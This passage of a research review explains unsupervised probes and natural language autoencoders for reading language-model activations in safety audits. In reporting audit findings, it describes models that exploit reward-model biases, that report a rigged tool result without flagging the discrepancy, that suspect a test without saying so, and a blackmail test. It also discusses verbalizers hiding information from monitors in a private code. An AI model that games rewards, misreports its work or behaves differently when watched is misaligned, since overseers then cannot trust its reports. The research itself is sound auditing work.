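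Contrast-Consistent Search failed because it learned to separate maths from politics, while bootstrapping failed because it marked all the liberal opinions as correct. This is a concern for work such as Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei's *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, which applies the coherence search to moral judgements because competing moral frameworks make it hard to construct an answer key. A coherent set of moral labels could simply reflect the outlook most prominent in the model's training text.

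Even in these tests, the methods had some help. Canavan and colleagues used the correct labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". They also read the activations from the layer where Contrast-Consistent Search had worked best on the unmodified maths problems. Someone working with questions that nobody can answer would know neither the right end of the scale nor the best layer. They might not notice a failure either, because a method that tracks political leaning still gives confident and consistent answers.

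### Adding easy labels and combining probes

People can often label easy questions even when they can't label hard ones. Easy-to-hard generalisation means training a method on the easy labels and hoping it works on the hard questions too. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger. At detecting malicious commands, it scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model, well above the unsupervised methods, but only 0.67 with the smaller one. The imbalance in the command data didn't affect the probe because it never trained on that data. Easy labels also settle the true/false swap, but on the political statements this probe still followed political leaning more than factual correctness.

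The researchers then tried adding the loss from the easy labels to the loss of Contrast-Consistent Search. The unsupervised loss was meant to find concepts that matter in the hard data, and the labels were meant to exclude the wrong ones. They also combined up to 256 probes, weighting each by its agreement with the others or by its accuracy on the easy questions. Only combinations of PCA probes favoured factual correctness over political leaning when that was the goal. But they did not solve the problem with the news comments, and no method did well on all three challenges.

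A probe that works on easy questions can also stop working as a conversation goes on. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes with correct labels on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They included conversations in which the model had agreed to give the opposite answer to every question, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by tracking what the model was about to say. They then had Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 read a conversation in which an AI gradually claims to be conscious.

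By the end, the probe's output on questions like "Do you experience qualia?" had reversed, while its output on general science questions had hardly changed. The same happened with a conversation in which an AI describes the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. A story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model represents what is true for the role it is playing. The equivalent in translation would be a word that changes meaning halfway through a document, but only when the document is about certain topics.

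### One bit per statement

A translator can use the same dictionary for every sentence. The dictionary stays roughly the same size as the text grows, so more text tests the same choices more times.

True/false labels do not automatically work this way. Knowing whether cats are mammals does not help determine whether sound can travel through a vacuum, so each new question adds one unknown bit. Negation consistency does not supply that bit. There are four ways to label a statement and its negation, and the rule excludes the two that give both the same label, which leaves the original choice between "yes" and "no".

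To connect the questions, a method has to assume that they have something in common. Contrast-Consistent Search assumes that one direction in the activations separates true from false, and the coherence search assumes that one concept explains all the labels. Either assumption makes the problem more like finding a single dictionary. But there are many coherent sets of beliefs, such as those a professor, a political party or a typical internet user might hold, whereas it is hard to think of a second way to read all of English that makes as much sense as the ordinary one.

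Statements are more tightly connected in some subjects than in others. A wrong belief about addition would contradict many other sums, so consistency might rule it out, but someone could be wrong about an isolated historical date without contradicting anything else they believed. Unsupervised elicitation should therefore be more reliable in mathematics than in subjects with many unconnected facts, provided that the method checks for more than consistency between a statement and its negation.

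Choosing among a limited number of coherent concepts would not take many labels. If a model represented 1,000 candidates, ten labelled statements could be enough to single one out, as long as each ruled out half of the remaining candidates. But a labelled statement can only separate candidates that disagree about it. It is easy to find a sum that a professor got wrong, or a fact that a political party denies. It is harder to distinguish what the model knows from what the best-informed people believe, because someone would have to label a statement that those people are wrong about.

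## Translating a model's internal activity into text

The methods in the previous section can only judge statements that someone has already written down, but people investigating an AI system often don't know which statements to test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes a model's activations in ordinary English without needing a question. Anthropic, where the method was developed, has used it to examine new Claude models before release.

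A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works much like back-translation. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short text called an explanation. A second model, the reconstructor, turns the explanation back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for recovering the original activation. It doesn't use correct explanations as labels, because nobody knows what they would be. Slava Chalnev developed a very similar method independently of the Anthropic team.

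### From an activation to text and back

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe an activation, which is inserted in place of one of the prompt's words. It doesn't receive the text the target model was processing. The reconstructor receives only the verbalizer's explanation.

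Let h be the activation, z the explanation and R(z) the reconstruction. Training minimises

E[‖h − R(z)‖²],

the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The average runs over activations from a large collection of text and over the explanations that the verbalizer writes for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length one, and they report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

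1 − E[‖h − R(z)‖²] / E[‖h − h̄‖²],

where h̄ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. For example, if guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the NLA would explain 70% of the variance.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary supervised training because the original activation is its correct answer. The verbalizer has no reference explanations to copy, so training scores each explanation it writes by the reconstructor's error and makes the better ones more likely. Lample and colleagues' translators treated each back-translation as a fixed input, but the verbalizer learns to write whatever makes the reconstructor's task easier. It is therefore under the same pressure to hide information in its output as CycleGAN, the image translator that hid information about photographs in the maps it generated.

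The loss doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even to be English. Adding a warm start and a penalty keeps the explanation readable.

### Summaries written by Claude

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. In some early runs, the text became garbled even though reconstruction was improving. They therefore begin with supervised training. They cut passages off at random points, and Claude Opus 4.5 describes the four or five features of each passage that would most help a language model predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the target model's activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

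This warm start typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance. Joint training on reconstruction then raises the figure to between 60% and 80%.

During joint training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from the way it wrote after the warm start. In simplified form, the quantity that it learns to maximise is the average of

−‖h − R(z)‖² − β log [V(z | h) / V₀(z | h)].

V(z | h) is the probability the current verbalizer gives to the explanation, V₀(z | h) is the probability the warm-started one gives it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A string of garbled words would be very unlikely under V₀, so it would have to improve reconstruction a great deal to outweigh the penalty.

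The method is unsupervised only in the sense that nobody labels the activations. Claude writes its summaries from the text without seeing the activations, so they describe what a good reader would conclude from the passage. A verbalizer that learned only to produce such summaries would resemble the human simulator in the diamond vault example, with Claude in place of the human. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

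Another approach is to train a model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about activations. This training requires examples in which people already know what the activation contains, for instance because the prompt gave the target model a particular instruction. An oracle can also guess the answer from the question. If someone asks whether an activation represents the user as Russian, "yes" may be a plausible guess whatever the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained verbalizers further to turn them into oracles, and found that small changes in a question's wording could shift the oracles' scores by 10%. One oracle confidently invented a reason about memorable brand names for an answer to a query about electronic locks.

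### Tests with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks in which they could predict what an activation should contain. Scores improved as reconstruction improved, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's score rose from 83% to 86%. But a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The results therefore show that the explanations contain information from the activations, but not that they reveal anything a reader of the text would miss.

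In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that a model represents but does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They removed documents that revealed the answer. For almost all of the 32 question phrasings, Qwen3-8B guessed more accurately from explanations of a few of its own activations than from the document itself.

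This result comes closest to what Christiano wanted from the Klingon model, because the method drew out information that prompting did not. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than either version just by reading the documents, so a more capable reader could have found the information without an NLA. The comparison also somewhat favours the explanations, because the verbalizer had a lot of extra training, including on summaries written by a stronger model, while the copy of Qwen3-8B that read the documents had none.

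Researchers can also create a known answer by training a model to keep a secret word. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the secret-keeping model's and gave the difference to a verbalizer. The explanations revealed the word for most of the models they tested.

### Checking for a hidden code

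If the verbalizer and the reconstructor shared a private code, rewriting the explanation should destroy that code, just as saving CycleGAN's map as a JPEG destroyed the hidden photograph. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, reordered their points and translated them into French. Each change made reconstruction only slightly worse, and this effect didn't grow during training. Shortening explanations to two or three sentences hurt reconstruction more, but shortening also removes information.

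*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a separate test on an NLA released by Anthropic, in which an unrelated model rewrote the explanations. Rewriting caused only 2.1% as much loss as substituting the explanation of a different activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores explanations with both the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer and an independent one, which would have no way to decode a private code.

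The information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words, though the words could still be false. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French can reveal a hidden code, but neither test would detect a consistent falsehood. For example, if the pair always used "minor success" for "great success", the swap would survive both.

### Changing a planned rhyme

Editing an explanation and observing what the target model does can expose some consistent falsehoods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

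To test this, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the explanation. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations. They took the difference between the two, Δ, and changed the target model's activation to

h + α ‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. The edit worked about half the time, and the second line then usually ended with "mouse" or "house". Some of the other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

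The round trip alone could not have provided this evidence, because it could still have succeeded if the verbalizer and the reconstructor had both consistently confused rabbits with mice. In that case, the edit would have pushed the rhyme in the wrong direction.

Another possible explanation for the result is that the edit simply made the word "mouse" more likely everywhere, whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and applied the difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. But its preference for even numbers depended on small details of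 the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

### Russian replies and other audits

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language of the reply long before it began, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

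The explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the cause was training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. They later found such data. This is some of the best evidence for NLAs because the confirmation came from material that was not used in the original reading, as with the tripod tablet for Linear B.

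In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the network supported this.

Auditors also want to know whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explanations showed signs that the model suspected a test in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding and on 26% of the problems in a popular programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. In the destructive coding test, the model never mentioned this suspicion. Nobody can check these figures directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried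 making the test prompts more realistic. The signs became less common or stayed at the same level in all eleven tests. Auditors can therefore use the percentages to compare tests, but not to estimate how often the model actually represents a situation as a test.

In a harder test, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor then had to work out why the model had dozens of odd habits, without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one. However, the verbalizer was a copy of the altered model, which had learned about these biases from invented documents. When an explanation mentioned reward-model biases, the information could therefore have come from the activation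 or from what the verbalizer had learned in training.

### True themes and invented details

NLA explanations contain many false statements about the text the target model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For Opus 4.6, the text supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people, places or works, and 24% of claims about other details. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring words were also more likely to be true.

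Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, yet the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training for the Claude models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. For each of the four NLAs that Anthropic had released, over 75% of the claims were unsupported by the text. A stricter judge or smaller models may explain some of the difference from the Opus figures.

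Lek and colleagues point out that the reconstruction loss can fail to reward an informative explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and an explanation narrows this down to north or south. The average of north and south is zero, as is the average of all four directions, so the explanation doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single guess.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up. If the noisy copy points north-east, the explanation "north or south" now helps a lot, because it rules out east. These are the results for the three models:

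| Model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard NLA | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims and kept about the same amount of useful information, but most of its claims were still unsupported.

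Bazzani and Mossing instead had Claude check the claims and reward accurate ones. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague, which is an easy way to avoid being wrong. Applying the reward only briefly at the end of training made the claims more accurate without making them vague. But Claude could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation. There are no ground-truth labels for claims about what the model represents internally, and accuracy on claims about the text may not carry over to them.

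Explanations can contain so many false claims and still allow good reconstruction because they only have to identify their activations. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can do this while describing the activation wrongly. Denamganaï's experiment supports them. The reconstructor turned pairs of explanations into activations, and Denamganaï measured which result was closer to the original. The correct explanation gave a closer result than an explanation of another activation in all 320 comparisons. When it was compared with a copy in which one claim had been made false, it gave the closer result only 60.2% of the time, which is compatible with guessing given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. A person would have a harder task than the reconstructor did, since people cannot compare an explanation with the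 original activation.

### Starting from false descriptions

The strongest challenge to NLAs is an experiment from the summer of 2026 that changed the warm start. Researchers used Anthropic's code to train two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. Claude wrote its usual descriptions of the text for one, but for the other they told it to write false statements related to the text. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on *arpilleras*, a kind of Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century.

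The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims in both NLAs' explanations of 1,000 new passages. They called a claim plausible if it was true of the passage, since nobody could check whether it was true of the activation.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
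| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, but one made about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. It would have been hard to tell which one from the reconstruction scores alone. The back-translation test with lowercase and capital letters had the same problem. Joint training also made the normal NLA less accurate than it had been after the warm start.

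The researchers suggest two possible reasons. First, a few true details may be enough for good reconstruction. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when it was trying to write falsehoods, and the part of an explanation about the last word matters most for reconstruction. An NLA whose warm start used only that part reached 0.67. Second, the false claims may have followed a pattern. If advertisements for craft workshops regularly led to false statements about the history of crafts, for example, the reconstructor could learn to infer the kind of text from the statement.

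Other changes to the warm start had no lasting effect. In one version, every description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", and the verbalizer learned to add it to every explanation. The sentence disappeared within the first 12% of joint training, because it took up space and, since it never changed, didn't help reconstruct the activation. A false claim can help if it varies with the activation, so training puts much less pressure on the verbalizer to drop it.

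The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's version. Its best NLA also made far fewer plausible claims than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, so a larger model might not give the same result. But the NLA for Opus 4.6 explained 61% of the variance, less than either of the experiment's two NLAs, which is further evidence that reconstruction is a poor measure of truth.

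In this experiment, then, whether the explanations were true depended mainly on what Claude had written for the warm start. This is a problem for eliciting latent knowledge, because Claude can describe a text correctly only if it understands it. If the target model knew something that neither people nor Claude knew, the warm start would contain no correct descriptions of it, and reconstruction would do little to favour a true explanation over a false one.

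### The verbalizer's own knowledge

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so a correct explanation may reflect knowledge stored in the verbalizer rather than in the target model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in two methods older than NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model without extra training. LIT trains the model to answer questions about activations, as an activation oracle does.

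They first asked questions such as which currency a country uses. Llama 3.1 answered 64% correctly on average when it only read the text, the same as with LIT and more than the 38% with Patchscopes. Earlier studies had used these questions to test both methods, but this result shows that answering them did not require access to the target model's activations.

Li and colleagues then trained a target model on biographies of invented people, with invented foods, sports and countries. The target model learned these facts, but neither method recovered any of them. In another version, the biographies assigned real foods and sports to people at random. When the verbalizers answered, their answers matched the stereotypes suggested by people's names better than the facts the target model had learned.

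The most informative comparison used a verbalizer that had itself learned the invented facts. Average accuracy over six kinds of fact was 35% with Patchscopes and 24% with LIT when the target model had also learned the facts, and 37% and 27% when it had never seen them. Each kind of fact had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. But a faithful translator should have done much worse when the target model did not have the information.

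These results may not fully apply to NLAs, which are trained differently. Starting the verbalizer as a copy of the target model helps because the two start with the same knowledge. But it also makes it harder to tell where an explanation came from, as in the audit of the model that favored chocolate. A cleaner test would give the target model a fact that the verbalizer had never learned and check whether the explanations revealed it.

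### Causes and unspoken reasoning

Auditors often want to know why a model did something. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether NLAs help with this by changing prompts and measuring the effect. In one example, Gemma 3 misread a short program that generates random numbers, giving the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently misled it.

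They collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a change to the prompt would affect the behaviour. One version of Claude saw only the conversation, while others could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle or another tool for reading activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. The explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

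Bazzani and Mossing got a similar result when they used NLAs to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, a better translator would not help.

NLAs might do better at revealing reasoning that a model doesn't write down. To test this, researchers gave open models about 900 competition maths problems and made them answer immediately. They read the NLA's explanation of the last activation before each answer. On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 each got 45 right. The explanations before those correct answers contained hints of a plausible method in 76% of cases for Gemma and 60% for Llama, but only 16% for each model looked anything like a chain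 of reasoning. Before wrong answers, one explanation for Gemma and none for Llama looked like a chain of reasoning.

Even the hints may not have come from the model's reasoning. The researchers asked another language model to invent explanations from the problem alone, and the best of ten let the reconstructor do as well as it did with the real explanation. The verbalizer could likewise have recovered the problem from the activation and made up a suitable method. It is also possible that these models do little reasoning that an explanation could reveal, in which case the low scores would not be due to the NLA.

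When Anthropic announced NLAs, it planned to keep using them in audits despite their limitations. Its researchers read the explanations for themes rather than single claims, and they try to confirm their findings with independent methods before fully trusting them. After their experiments on prompts, Karvonen and colleagues similarly recommended treating causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them by intervening.

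It is easier to investigate an alarming explanation than to conclude from the absence of one that nothing is wrong. The Russian replies gave researchers a specific hypothesis that they could check by searching the training data. But in a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail someone, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, and the NLA detected this suspicion less often than the model stated it. The researchers had sampled only 50 words from each long response, because an NLA writes hundreds of words for every activation and takes too much computation to run on all of them. Yet even the explanations for words right next to the stated suspicion did not mention it.
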